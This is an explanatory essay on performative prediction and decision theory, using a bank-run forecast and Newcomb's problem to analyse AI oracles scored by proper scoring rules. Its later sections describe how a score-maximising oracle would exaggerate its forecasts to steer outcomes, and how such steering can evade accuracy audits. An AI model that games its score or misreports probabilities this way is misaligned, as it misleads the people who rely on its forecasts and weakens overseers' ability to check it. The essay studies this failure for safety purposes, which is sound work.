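# Predictors as decision-makers: decision theory for predictions that affect their own outcomes

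## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

Some predictions change how likely they are to come true. A traffic service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. A bank rates a borrower as risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Researchers call such predictions performative. A performative prediction is self-fulfilling if it makes itself true and self-negating if it makes itself false. A forecaster who knows that a forecast will have such effects is choosing among answers with different consequences. Decision theory, the study of how to choose, therefore applies to forecasting too, with accuracy as the goal.

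Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with exact numbers. A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and depositors read the forecast before they decide whether to withdraw their money. Write p for the probability of a run that the newspaper announces. Once it has done so, the true chance of a run is

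f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Announced probability of a run | True chance once announced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 82.1% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

If the newspaper announces 30%, depositors stay calm enough that the chance falls to 24.6%, so the announcement is too high. If it announces 80%, the chance rises slightly above that. But at p = 0.1 the first bracket is zero, so the whole product is zero and f(0.1) = 0.1. The product is also zero at 0.6 and 0.9. The newspaper could therefore announce 10%, 60% or 90% and be right in each case, although the bank's prospects would be very different.

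The response function f takes the announced probability and returns the probability that results. A forecast with f(p) = p is called a fixed point, or a self-fulfilling prediction. The second name comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a parable about a bank run. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds a condition he finds implicit in Merton, that at least some of the people involved must mistake the direction of causation. Depositors think they are reacting to a bank's insolvency, but their withdrawals are causing it. A forecaster who knows f understands how the forecast affects the outcome, which makes the forecast a choice.

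### When a true forecast exists

If f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the chance jump, then it has at least one fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain why by drawing f in a square. The announced probability runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom, the resulting chance runs from 0 to 1 up the side, and the two are equal on the diagonal. The curve of f starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is true. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle instead of a line, and one needs Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a result in topology by which any continuous map of the triangle into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The theorem covers larger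 numbers of outcomes in the same way.

The curve of f may cross the diagonal more than once, as it does for the bank. A theorem of Stefan Banach rules this out when the forecast's influence is weak enough, which here means that the slope of f always stays between −k and k for some number k smaller than 1. If 20% and 70% were both fixed points, the chance would rise by 50 points as the forecast rose by 50 points, so the average slope between them would be exactly 1. This is impossible if the slope never exceeds k. In the bank example, the slope at 60% is 1.225. Depositors overreact to the forecast around that point, which makes the other two fixed points possible.

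Banach's theorem also supplies a method for finding the fixed point. The forecaster announces any probability, sees what chance results, announces that chance next time, and repeats. When the slope condition holds, the forecasts converge on the single true one. Without the condition, the outcome can depend on the starting forecast. A newspaper that starts at 55% finds a chance of 53.8%, and its forecasts keep falling until they settle at 10%. If it starts at 65%, they rise to 90%. It reaches the fixed point at 60% only if it starts there. The forecasts may also never settle. If forecasts were perfectly self-negating, with response function f(p) = 1 − p, the only fixed point would be 50%, but a forecaster who started at 30% would alternate between 30% and 70% forever.

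Economists once disputed whether anyone could forecast social events correctly. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic theory and statistics could not produce economic forecasts, because people would react to any forecast with enough authority in ways that changed the outcome. Two papers responded to him in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the reported leader (a bandwagon effect) or the reported loser (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a public prediction from a private one, which the forecaster keeps secret and which therefore doesn't affect the outcome. If P is the public forecast of a price and R(P) is the price that results, then a correct public forecast is a P with R(P) = P, and Brouwer's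 fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists as long as R is continuous and bounded. They concluded that the real difficulty of social forecasting is getting the private prediction right.

This shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to make one. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know R itself, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief gives a different correct forecast, so a correct forecast could exist without any forecaster ever learning what it is. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) models a whole economy under uncertainty and finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *Predictability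 and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) still maintains that, conceptually, at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating public predictions.

Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam are hermits. In the square, a crowd of hermits produces a falling curve, which crosses the diagonal exactly once if it is continuous. A crowd of trackers produces a rising curve, which may cross it many times. So a forecaster can choose among several predictions that would come true mainly when people follow one another.

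The 1954 argument relies on continuity and can fail without it. Suppose the government guarantees all deposits whenever the newspaper announces a 50% or higher chance of a run, and does nothing otherwise. The chance of a run is 5% with the guarantee and 70% without it. Every forecast below 50% is then too low and every forecast of 50% or more is too high, so no fixed point exists. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can get around this by randomising. If the newspaper announced 49% about seven times in ten and 51% the rest of the time, its average forecast and the frequency of runs would both be about 50%. Its forecasts would pass any test too coarse to tell 49% from 51%. Perdomo proves that such forecasts always exist for bounded outcomes, however discontinuous the response function, and that one can find them efficiently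 from data without knowing the function beforehand.

He also shows that a forecaster can pass every such test and still explain none of the variation in what happens, even when different forecasts would have made outcomes far easier to predict. The old question was whether a public forecast could be correct. When more than one forecast would be correct, the forecaster needs a further standard for choosing between them, and the usual one is a score.

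### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probabilities announced and the outcome that then occurs. Write pᵢ for the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome i. Two rules come up constantly. If outcome i occurs, the logarithmic rule pays

S(p, i) = log pᵢ,

and the quadratic rule pays

S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²).

The logarithmic score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models. The quadratic score is equivalent to the Brier score, which is common in weather forecasting.

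Both rules are strictly proper. This means that a forecaster who believes the true probabilities are q, and whose report cannot affect the outcome, expects the highest score from reporting q and a lower one from reporting anything else. A little algebra confirms it for the quadratic rule with two outcomes. If the forecaster believes that the chance of a run is q and announces p, the expected score is

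q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

The first two terms depend only on the world. The report affects only the last term, which penalizes the gap between report and belief and is zero only when p = q. Someone who believes the chance is 10% expects a score of 0.82 from reporting 10% and 0.74 from reporting 30%. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), which also peaks only at p = q.

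All this assumes that q stays fixed while the forecaster considers different values of p. If q = f(p), q changes with p, and "the best forecast" becomes ambiguous. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two meanings. The paper covers machine-learning models whose predictions shape the data later used to judge them, but its definitions apply directly to a single forecast. In both definitions, S(p, q) is the expected score of report p when the true probabilities are q.

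A forecast p is performatively optimal if it maximises S(p, f(p)), meaning that no other forecast would score higher when each is scored in the world it would bring about.

A forecast p* is performatively stable if, among all reports p, it maximises S(p, f(p*)). In other words, no other report would score better against f(p*), the chance that results from announcing p*. Under a strictly proper rule, the best report against f(p*) is f(p*) itself, so the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, where p* = f(p*). The bank example has three.

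The optimal forecast has the highest score by definition, but Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that it need not be a fixed point, also called a stable point. Stability is easier to check than optimality. A newspaper can publish its forecast, collect data on what follows, and see whether another number would have fitted the data better. To check optimality, it would have to know how depositors would have reacted to unpublished forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where what people hear never challenges what they already believe.

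Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty. An honest forecaster reports what it believes, so if its belief depends on its report, the only honest reports are those it still believes after making them. They also have a practical reason: if the gap between p and f(p) could be any size, a depositor who read "20%" would have no idea how likely a run was. The depositor could still act on an approximate fixed point, where the gap is small.

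### Why people hoped that oracles would be safer

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, here by stating probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues cite work by Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom, from 2012 to 2014, on oracles as a design for keeping very capable systems safe. A system that acts in the world to achieve a goal may do so in ways nobody wanted. An oracle has no goal for the world and takes no action in it; people decide what to do with its answers. A strictly proper scoring rule looks like the right objective for such a system because it rewards accuracy rather than any particular outcome. The designers would only have to compare forecasts with outcomes, which would spare them the notoriously hard task of writing down human values.

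The bank example suggests that answering a question may not be harmless. The newspaper's system outputs only a number, but whether it says 10% or 90% may determine whether the bank survives, and either answer would be honest. Oesterheld and colleagues say that an oracle would ideally not think about how to influence the world, but that if it does, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones. They also note that if people could rely on a system to report fixed points, they might ask it only questions that have a single, desirable one. Whether a system would report fixed points, and which ones, depends on how it reasons about the connection between its answer and the outcome. Decision theorists have argued about this kind of connection for more than fifty years, mostly over one puzzle.

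### Newcomb's problem and three ways to reason

Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it this way. There are two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast your choice. If it forecast that you would take only the opaque box, that box contains $1,000,000. If it forecast that you would take both, the opaque box is empty. You know all of this.

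| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act with the best expected outcome, weighting each possible outcome by its probability given that act. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Given that you take one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so you expect $990,000. Given that you take both, the probability is 0.01 and you expect $11,000, so an evidential reasoner takes one box.

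Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing you do now can change that. Let r be the probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth r × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever r is, so a causal reasoner takes both.

CDT takes into account how an act influences the outcome, so it doesn't always recommend the act that is better in every column of the table. The encyclopedia gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. He has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely. A causal reasoner counts that influence in full, but ignores any correlation between her act and the outcome that isn't due to the act's effects.

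People who take one box tend to end up richer, and many philosophers consider this a decisive objection to CDT. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that once the boxes are filled, anyone who leaves the $1,000 behind would have done better to take it. They can accept that it would be rational to become a one-boxer before the predictor makes its forecast. Not everyone agrees that EDT favours one box. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence her choice could give her about the forecast, so on EDT she should take both.

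Updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses a policy, a complete mapping from possible observations to acts, and judges it by the beliefs the agent held before observing anything. CDT and EDT instead choose the best current act given everything the agent has learned. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, credits the idea to Wei Dai. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the procedure in two steps. The agent first computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and keeps the best one. When an input arrives, the agent returns the output that mapping assigns to it. In Newcomb's problem, the policy of taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 by the agent's beliefs before any observation, so an updateless reasoner follows it.

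EDT and UDT agree here, but they disagree in a version where both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Once you see the million, your choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains, so an evidential reasoner takes both boxes, as a causal one does. An updateless reasoner still leaves the $1,000, because agents with that policy almost always find the million. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports that when he taught the original problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were evidential reasoners. After some discussion, many of the one-boxers agreed that their argument also applied to the transparent version, a conclusion EDT cannot accommodate.

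A forecast that depositors read in the newspaper is more like the student's studying than like Newcomb's boxes, because it affects the outcome through ordinary causes. But David Lewis observed in 1979 that Newcomb's problem doesn't require an uncanny predictor. Two psychological twins who must each decide, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate face the same problem, because each twin's choice is evidence of what the other will do but has no effect on it. Two copies of a forecasting program are related in the same way. If depositors read one copy's forecast while the other's stays sealed, the sealed forecast is evidence about the bank run but does not cause it.

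## Why would a predictor that wants only accuracy steer the world?

In the public case, depositors read the newspaper's own forecast, so even a causal reasoner takes the forecast's influence into account. Suppose the forecasting system knows the response function f and aims only to maximize its expected quadratic score. It could announce 10% or 90%, either of which would exactly match the resulting probability of a run and earn 0.82, but it would score higher by announcing that a run is certain.

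A system that announces 100% under the quadratic rule scores 1 if the run happens and −1 if it doesn't. After that announcement the chance of a run is 94.6%, so the expected score is 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892. This is higher than the expected score for announcing any probability that would match the resulting chance of a run, so the system does best by announcing 100% even though it correctly predicts that the chance will be 94.6%.

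### Matching the outcome and making it predictable

The expected quadratic score, q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)², is an honest forecaster's expected score minus a penalty for the mismatch between the forecast p and the true probability q. The honest forecaster's score, q² + (1 − q)², measures how predictable the outcome is. It is 0.5 when a run is as likely as not and 1 when the outcome is certain. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use the general version of this split, calling the mismatch "divergence" and the uncertainty in the outcome itself "entropy".

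A weather forecaster can raise her expected score only by bringing her prediction p closer to the actual probability q, whereas the newspaper can also change q. If it announces 100%, it loses about 0.006 for the mismatch between p and q, but the outcome becomes more predictable, which raises the part of the score that depends on predictability from 0.82 to 0.898.

A system that does this arguably wants a high score rather than accuracy. A forecaster who cared only about the mismatch between the forecast and the actual probability would be equally happy with 10%, 60% and 90%. But the usual measures of accuracy also depend on how predictable the outcome is. The most familiar one is the squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened (counting a run as 1 and no run as 0). The expected squared error is 0.09 for the honest forecast of 90% and 0.054 for the false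 forecast of 100%. Anyone who compared track records would conclude that the forecaster who says 100% is more accurate.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to be good at prediction, which they call learning and steering. A forecaster learns by fitting the world as it currently is, and steers by changing the world so that it is easier to predict. We can separate the two effects by calculating how a new forecast would score if the world didn't change. Suppose the newspaper has been announcing a 90% chance of a run and considers switching to 100%. If the chance stayed at 90%, the switch would lower the expected score from 0.82 to 0.80. But the switch raises the chance to 94.6%, which brings the new forecast's expected score up to 0.892. The newspaper therefore loses 0.02 by fitting current conditions worse and gains 0.092 by steering.

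*Performative Power* (2022), by Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, discusses firms that make predictions about their own customers. A firm with enough influence can reduce its prediction error by steering customers towards more predictable behaviour, even if it doesn't otherwise care what they do.

In the bank example, an observer with enough data could notice that 100% was too high. Steering can't always be detected this way. Boeken and colleagues imagine a forecaster who reports on two roads. Jams are hard to predict on Route A but easy on Route B. If the forecaster predicts a terrible jam on Route A, every driver takes Route B, and the forecaster earns a good score there. Since no one drives on Route A, nobody finds out that the forecast for it was false.

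They also give a numerical version, adapted from work by Othman and Sandholm. A decision maker has two options, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance. She asks an expert to forecast the chance of success under each, picks the option with the higher forecast, and pays the expert more the lower the squared error of the forecast for that option. If the expert is honest, she picks the better option, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the expert instead forecasts 20% for the better option and 25% for the other, she picks the worse option, and the expected squared error falls to about 0.19. The expert's lie halves her chance of success, but she can only check the forecast for the option she picked, which was accurate.

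### The bank under two scoring rules

The table shows the bank example for several announcements. Predictability is q² + (1 − q)², where q = f(p), and the quadratic score is predictability minus the mismatch penalty. The logarithmic scores use natural logarithms.

| Announced | True chance | Predictability | Mismatch penalty | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.851 | 0.013 | 0.838 | −∞ |
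| 3.1% | 8.2% | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 | −0.314 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | 0.883 | 0.003 | 0.880 | −0.252 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 | −∞ |

Under the quadratic rule, the score has a lower peak at 3.1%, where the bank has an 8.2% chance of a run, and a higher one at 100%. A forecaster who compared all possible announcements would choose 100%, but one who started at 10% and improved the score in small steps would stop at 3.1%. The system's choice therefore decides whether a run is almost certain or very unlikely, although the two scores differ by only 0.048 points.

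The logarithmic rule never makes it worthwhile to announce 100% while the truth is 94.6%, because the forecaster would then have a 5.4% chance of a score of minus infinity. The best announcement is about 97.3%, which makes the true chance about 93.7%. Its expected score is

0.937 × log 0.973 + 0.063 × log 0.027 ≈ −0.026 − 0.226 = −0.252,

compared with −0.325 for either of the honest forecasts at 10% and 90%. An error of 3.6 percentage points may look harmless, but it is large at this end of the scale. The newspaper puts the bank's chance of escaping a run at 2.7% when it is really 6.3%, more than twice as high.

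### Why the forecaster goes past the truth

The same thing happens under other scoring rules, and a little calculus shows why. For a given rule, let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true chance is p. If the rule is strictly proper, G is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives a geometric picture of how the rule works. By reporting p, the expert picks the straight line that touches the curve at p. Her expected score is then the height of that line above q, the true chance. Write g(p) for the slope of the curve at p. The height of the line is

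S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

Every such line lies below the curve except where it touches. If the expert can't affect q, she does best with the line that touches at q, so she reports q. But if her report changes q, she may prefer a line that touches somewhere other than the resulting q, if that line is high enough there.

To find the best report, put q = f(p) into the formula and differentiate with respect to p. The product rule gives

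g(p) + g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)(f′(p) − 1),

and the two lone copies of g(p) cancel, leaving

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, this must equal zero there, so

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p) / g′(p).

The left-hand side is how much the report overstates the truth. At a fixed point it is zero, so the right-hand side would have to be zero too. This happens only if f is flat at that point, so that a slightly different forecast would have no effect, or if g is zero there. For the quadratic and logarithmic rules, g is zero only at 50%.

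At the bank's 90% fixed point, f′ is 0.64 and the quadratic rule's g is 1.6, so the score rises at a rate of 1.024 as the forecast rises. If the newspaper announces 91% instead of 90%, the chance of a run becomes 90.62%. The penalty for the mismatch between the two is 0.00003, while the gain from making the outcome more predictable is 0.01005, more than three hundred times as much. The penalty is so small near the truth because it grows with the square of the error, whereas the gain grows in direct proportion to the change in the chance of a run. A small exaggeration therefore raises the score even if the forecaster's influence is modest.

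The formula can also be read in terms of bets. Imagine a share that pays $1 only if the run happens. Tim Roughgarden's course notes *CS269I* give the standard advice that if you think the event has probability p, you should buy whenever the price is below p. A trader who follows this advice and can't affect the event stops buying when the price reaches her true belief, so her stopping price reveals that belief. *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (2017) notes the known equivalence between scoring rules of the relevant kind and markets in which a formula sets the price. Announcing p corresponds to trading until the price is p. The slope g(p) is then the number of shares the trader holds, since it equals the difference between what the forecaster earns if the event happens and what she earns if it doesn't.

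The market opens at 50 cents. With the quadratic score multiplied by 100 for convenience, the price rises by one cent for every four shares the trader buys. When it reaches 99 cents, she owns 196 shares and the chance of a run on the bank is 94.31%. Four more shares would cost about 99.5 cents each but be worth only 94.6 cents each, so she would lose about 20 cents on them. However, buying them would push the price to a dollar and raise the chance of a run to 94.6%, adding 56 cents to the value of the shares she already owns. She therefore buys them, because her earlier bets give her a financial stake in a run, even though she doesn't otherwise care what happens to the bank.

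Multiplying the condition for the best report by g′(p) puts it in the trader's terms:

g′(p)(p − f(p)) = f′(p)g(p).

The left side is her loss on the shares she is about to overpay for, and the right side is her gain on the shares she already owns. Under the logarithmic rule, the two are equal at about 97.3%. Under the quadratic rule, the gain still exceeds the loss when the price reaches a dollar, and she stops only because the price can't go any higher.

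### Which self-fulfilling forecast pays best?

Even if the system could announce only fixed points, some would earn it a higher expected score than others. There is no mismatch at a fixed point, so the expected score is G(p). Because G is strictly convex, its value between two points is lower than at one or both of them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, a fixed point that is a weighted average of other fixed points scores lower than at least one of them. With two outcomes, the best fixed point must therefore be the lowest or the highest. In the bank example, the system would never choose 60%, whichever strictly proper rule the newspaper used.

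If the rule treats both outcomes alike, as the quadratic and logarithmic rules do, the system prefers whichever fixed point is further from 50%, which is the one with lower entropy. The bank's fixed points, 10% and 90%, are equally far from 50%, so the system is indifferent between a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably fail. Something unrelated to accuracy or the depositors would have to break the tie.

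A rule can also favour one outcome and still be strictly proper. Suppose a rule pays 2p − p² if there is a run and −p² if there isn't. Then G(p) = p², so honest forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% earn 0.01, 0.36 and 0.81, and the forecaster wants the run. The rule is half the quadratic score, minus a constant, plus a bonus of 1 whenever a run occurs. A forecaster with no influence on the bank would ignore the bonus, because no report could make it more likely, which is why the definition of strict properness doesn't exclude it. Under this rule the best announcement is again 100%. Under its mirror image, which pays the bonus when there is no run, the best announcement is about 2%, and the true chance is about 8%.

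So for the same bank and the same forecaster, one rule leads to a 94.6% chance of a run and the other to a chance of about 8%, even though both count as rewarding honest beliefs. Someone who knew how depositors would react might choose the rule that steers the forecaster towards good outcomes. But the designer would then have to decide which outcomes are good, which building an oracle was supposed to avoid, and would also have to know f for every question.

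### How often the best report is false

Oesterheld and colleagues show that even when there is only one fixed point, a predictor can earn a higher score by reporting something else. Their Proposition 1 establishes this for any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. In each case, there is a response function that has no other fixed point and gives the predictor this incentive, even though its slope is always below 1, meaning that a change in the forecast changes the outcome's probability by a smaller amount.

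The proof begins with a world in which every forecast comes true, so that f(p) = p. Every report is then honest, and because G is convex, some more extreme report scores higher than the given forecast. The proof then pulls f slightly towards the given forecast, so that this forecast becomes the only fixed point. The more extreme report is now slightly inaccurate, but scores change continuously, so it still scores higher if the pull is weak enough.

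The influence doesn't have to be nearly that strong. Suppose the chance of a run is 70% if the newspaper announces 70%, and moves by only a quarter of a point for each point the forecast moves. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 70%, which has an expected score of 0.58 under the quadratic rule. Announcing 80% makes the chance 72.5% and gives the highest expected score, 0.59. This undermines the hope that people could use an oracle safely by asking it only questions with a single, desirable fixed point, because an oracle that maximises its expected score won't report the fixed point. The biased coin that Perdomo and colleagues use to separate optimal from stable predictions behaves in the same way. The optimal prediction coincides with the ordinary one if the prediction has no influence, and moves away from it as the influence grows.

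According to Theorem 2 of Oesterheld and colleagues, such cases are typical. The theorem assumes that the response function f is drawn at random from a distribution over twice continuously differentiable functions. For any forecast p, the value and slope of f at p must have a joint probability density, and a single bound must hold for all these densities. A smooth Gaussian process, a common way to model an unknown curve, meets this condition. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both optimal and a fixed point, for any strictly proper scoring rule that is smooth enough. By the calculus above, such a forecast could exist under the quadratic rule only if the curve of f crossed the diagonal exactly at 50% or was flat where it crossed. A randomly drawn curve has probability 0 of doing either.

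The theorem's density condition excludes the case where forecasts have no influence, in which f is flat everywhere and honesty is optimal. The theorem also doesn't cover forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. If announcing that a run was certain made it certain, the announcement would be true and optimal and would earn the highest possible quadratic score, but it would not be a success for honest forecasting. Forecasts that are almost never exactly right can still almost always be nearly right, so in practice the size of the error is what matters.

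### How far from the truth

The condition for the best report implies a bound on its error. If the slope of f stays between −L and L, the best report misses the truth by at most L times the largest value of |g(p)|/g′(p). For the quadratic rule, this ratio is |p − ½|, so the error is at most L/2. For the logarithmic rule, the ratio is at most about 0.22, which makes the bound less than half as large. Theorem 3 gives the general bound for any number of outcomes. With two outcomes, a designer can choose rules that make the ratio as small as she likes, but these rules set extremely uneven stakes.

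If L is below 1 and the fixed point is unique, Theorem 4 bounds the distance between the best report and the fixed point. The bound is the limit on the error divided by 1 − L, which is L/(2(1 − L)) for the quadratic rule. It already reaches 1 at L = 2/3, and is useless from there on because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. It doesn't apply to the bank, because the slope of f there reaches 1.245.

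At L = ½, the bounds allow a forecast to be up to 25 percentage points from the true chance and up to 50 from the fixed point, and a forecaster can come very close to both limits. Suppose f is linear with slope ½ and a fixed point at 51%. The honest forecast of 51% scores 0.5002. Announcing 100% makes the true chance 75.5% and scores 0.51. The forecaster gains about 0.01 in score by overstating the true chance by 24.5 percentage points, and it raises that chance by the same amount.

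A forecaster can also steer the outcome a long way while making only a small error. If the slope is 0.97 and the only fixed point is 60%, the best report under the quadratic rule is again 100%, and the true chance is then 98.8%. An auditor would find an error of just over one point, even though the forecaster had made an uncertain event nearly certain. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper rule, there is no useful bound on the distance between the report and the fixed point as the slope approaches 1. Accuracy tests would therefore be least informative about steering in the cases where the forecaster had the most influence.

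Simulations show what typical errors look like. They used two outcomes and linear response functions with slopes between 0 and 1, and varied the position of the fixed point. Under both the quadratic and the logarithmic rule, the largest errors matched the theoretical bounds up to a slope of ½. At steeper slopes the errors shrank, because the response function came closer to making every forecast true.

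The larger experiment used the quadratic rule and five outcomes. The researchers generated a thousand random linear response functions. For each one, they drew five probability distributions, one for each outcome that the forecaster might declare certain. Any less confident forecast produced the corresponding mixture of the five. They then computed each function's fixed point and the report with the highest expected score. They abandoned 52 runs that hadn't finished within two minutes, which left 948.

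| | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from best report to truth | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance from best report to fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. Moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another is a distance of about 0.1, so the average best report misstated the truth by roughly that much. The errors were usually far below the bounds based on the forecaster's influence alone. They correlated weakly with the strength of that influence (0.31) and somewhat more with how far the fixed point was from giving all five outcomes equal chances (0.41). This fits the betting story, in which a forecaster with a lopsided position has more to gain from influencing the outcome.

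Oesterheld and colleagues call this a toy setting and offer the numbers as an initial estimate. Nobody knows whether real forecasts influence events in a way that resembles the simulations' five randomly drawn distributions. The simulated forecaster is also given the exact response function and finds the exact optimum, whereas a real one would have to learn from experience how people react, and some ways of learning lead to fixed points instead. But the design also understates the problem in some ways. Apart from degenerate cases, a linear response function of this sort has only one fixed point, so the simulations leave out cases like the bank's, where the forecaster can also choose which of several very different futures to make true.

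## When is choosing a prediction a Newcomb problem?

The question here is which forecast the newspaper's system should make, so the system is the one choosing. Its choice is a Newcomb problem only if the forecast is correlated with something that affects the score and that the forecast doesn't cause. If the newspaper were instead the predictor in Newcomb's problem, the people responding to its forecast would be the ones choosing. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, considers a predictor that tells people what it expects them to do. If they would go along with any of several predictions, the predictor controls them by picking one, although they chose the pattern of responses it picks from, which for the bank is f.

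In the public case, depositors react to the published number itself, so causal and evidential reasoners expect the same score, S(p, f(p)), from announcing p, and both choose 100% under the quadratic rule. An updateless reasoner also chooses 100%, because a policy with no observations to respond to is just a single report.

This assumes that f describes both what an announced forecast causes and what it is evidence of. The two could differ for an outsider, since a high forecast might be evidence that the system had received alarming accounts. But the system already has the accounts, so its own forecast gives it no further evidence about them.

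Choosing a causal reasoner therefore does not stop the newspaper's system from steering depositors. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, two of Oesterheld's co-authors, make a similar point in a forum post on different kinds of oracle. Causal oracles ignore only their logical connection to copies of themselves and similar models, and Hudson and Treutlein expect them to be the kind more likely to make overt self-fulfilling prophecies at critical moments.

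### The twin case

Now suppose the newspaper runs two copies of its program on the same data. It publishes one copy's forecast and seals the other's in an envelope until the bank has either survived or failed, then scores the sealed forecast. Depositors never see the sealed forecast, but the program is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. If the sealed forecast is 90%, the published one was 90% too.

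Suppose for the moment that the program can report only 90% or 100%. The sealed copy's expected quadratic score depends on both reports:

| | Twin announced 90% | Twin announced 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Seal 90% | 0.820 | 0.894 |
| Seal 100% | 0.800 | 0.892 |

Dominance, the principle of taking whatever is better in every case, favors sealing 90%, which scores higher than 100% in both columns. But the copies always agree, so only the top left and bottom right cells can occur. A program that reports 100% scores 0.892 and one that reports 90% scores 0.820, so maximizing expected utility favors 100%. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes Newcomb's problem as a conflict between these two principles.

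The sealed report is the act, and reporting 90% corresponds to taking both boxes. The twin's announcement is the correlated state, like the contents of the opaque box, and it fixes the chance of a run. The payoff is the score, which has two parts, much like the money. The part that measures predictability corresponds to the $1,000,000, because it is 0.820 or 0.898 depending only on what the twin announced. The sealed copy can affect only the other part, the penalty for mismatch, and keeping that penalty small corresponds to getting the $1,000.

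The usual guarantee that scoring rules reward honesty doesn't cover this case. Boeken and colleagues find its main assumption stated in a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, which says that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. The sealed copy satisfies that assumption, but if it reasons evidentially it will still exaggerate, because its estimate of the chance of a run changes with each report it considers. The guarantee needs that estimate to stay fixed, and a lack of causal influence keeps it fixed only for a reasoner who ignores non-causal dependence.

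### Where the analogy fails

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains, so a causal reasoner doesn't need an opinion about the contents. This is no longer true of the twin case once the program can report any number from 0% to 100%, because the best sealed report then depends on what the twin announced. If the twin announced 100%, the best sealed report is 94.6%. If the twin announced 10%, the best report is 10%, and a report of 90% would score −0.46.

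This is because the predictor is rewarded for accuracy, and the state correlated with its report also determines which reports are accurate. A causal reasoner has to work out what its twin announced before it can choose, and its best evidence is the report it is about to make. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this circular reasoning can settle only on a fixed point.

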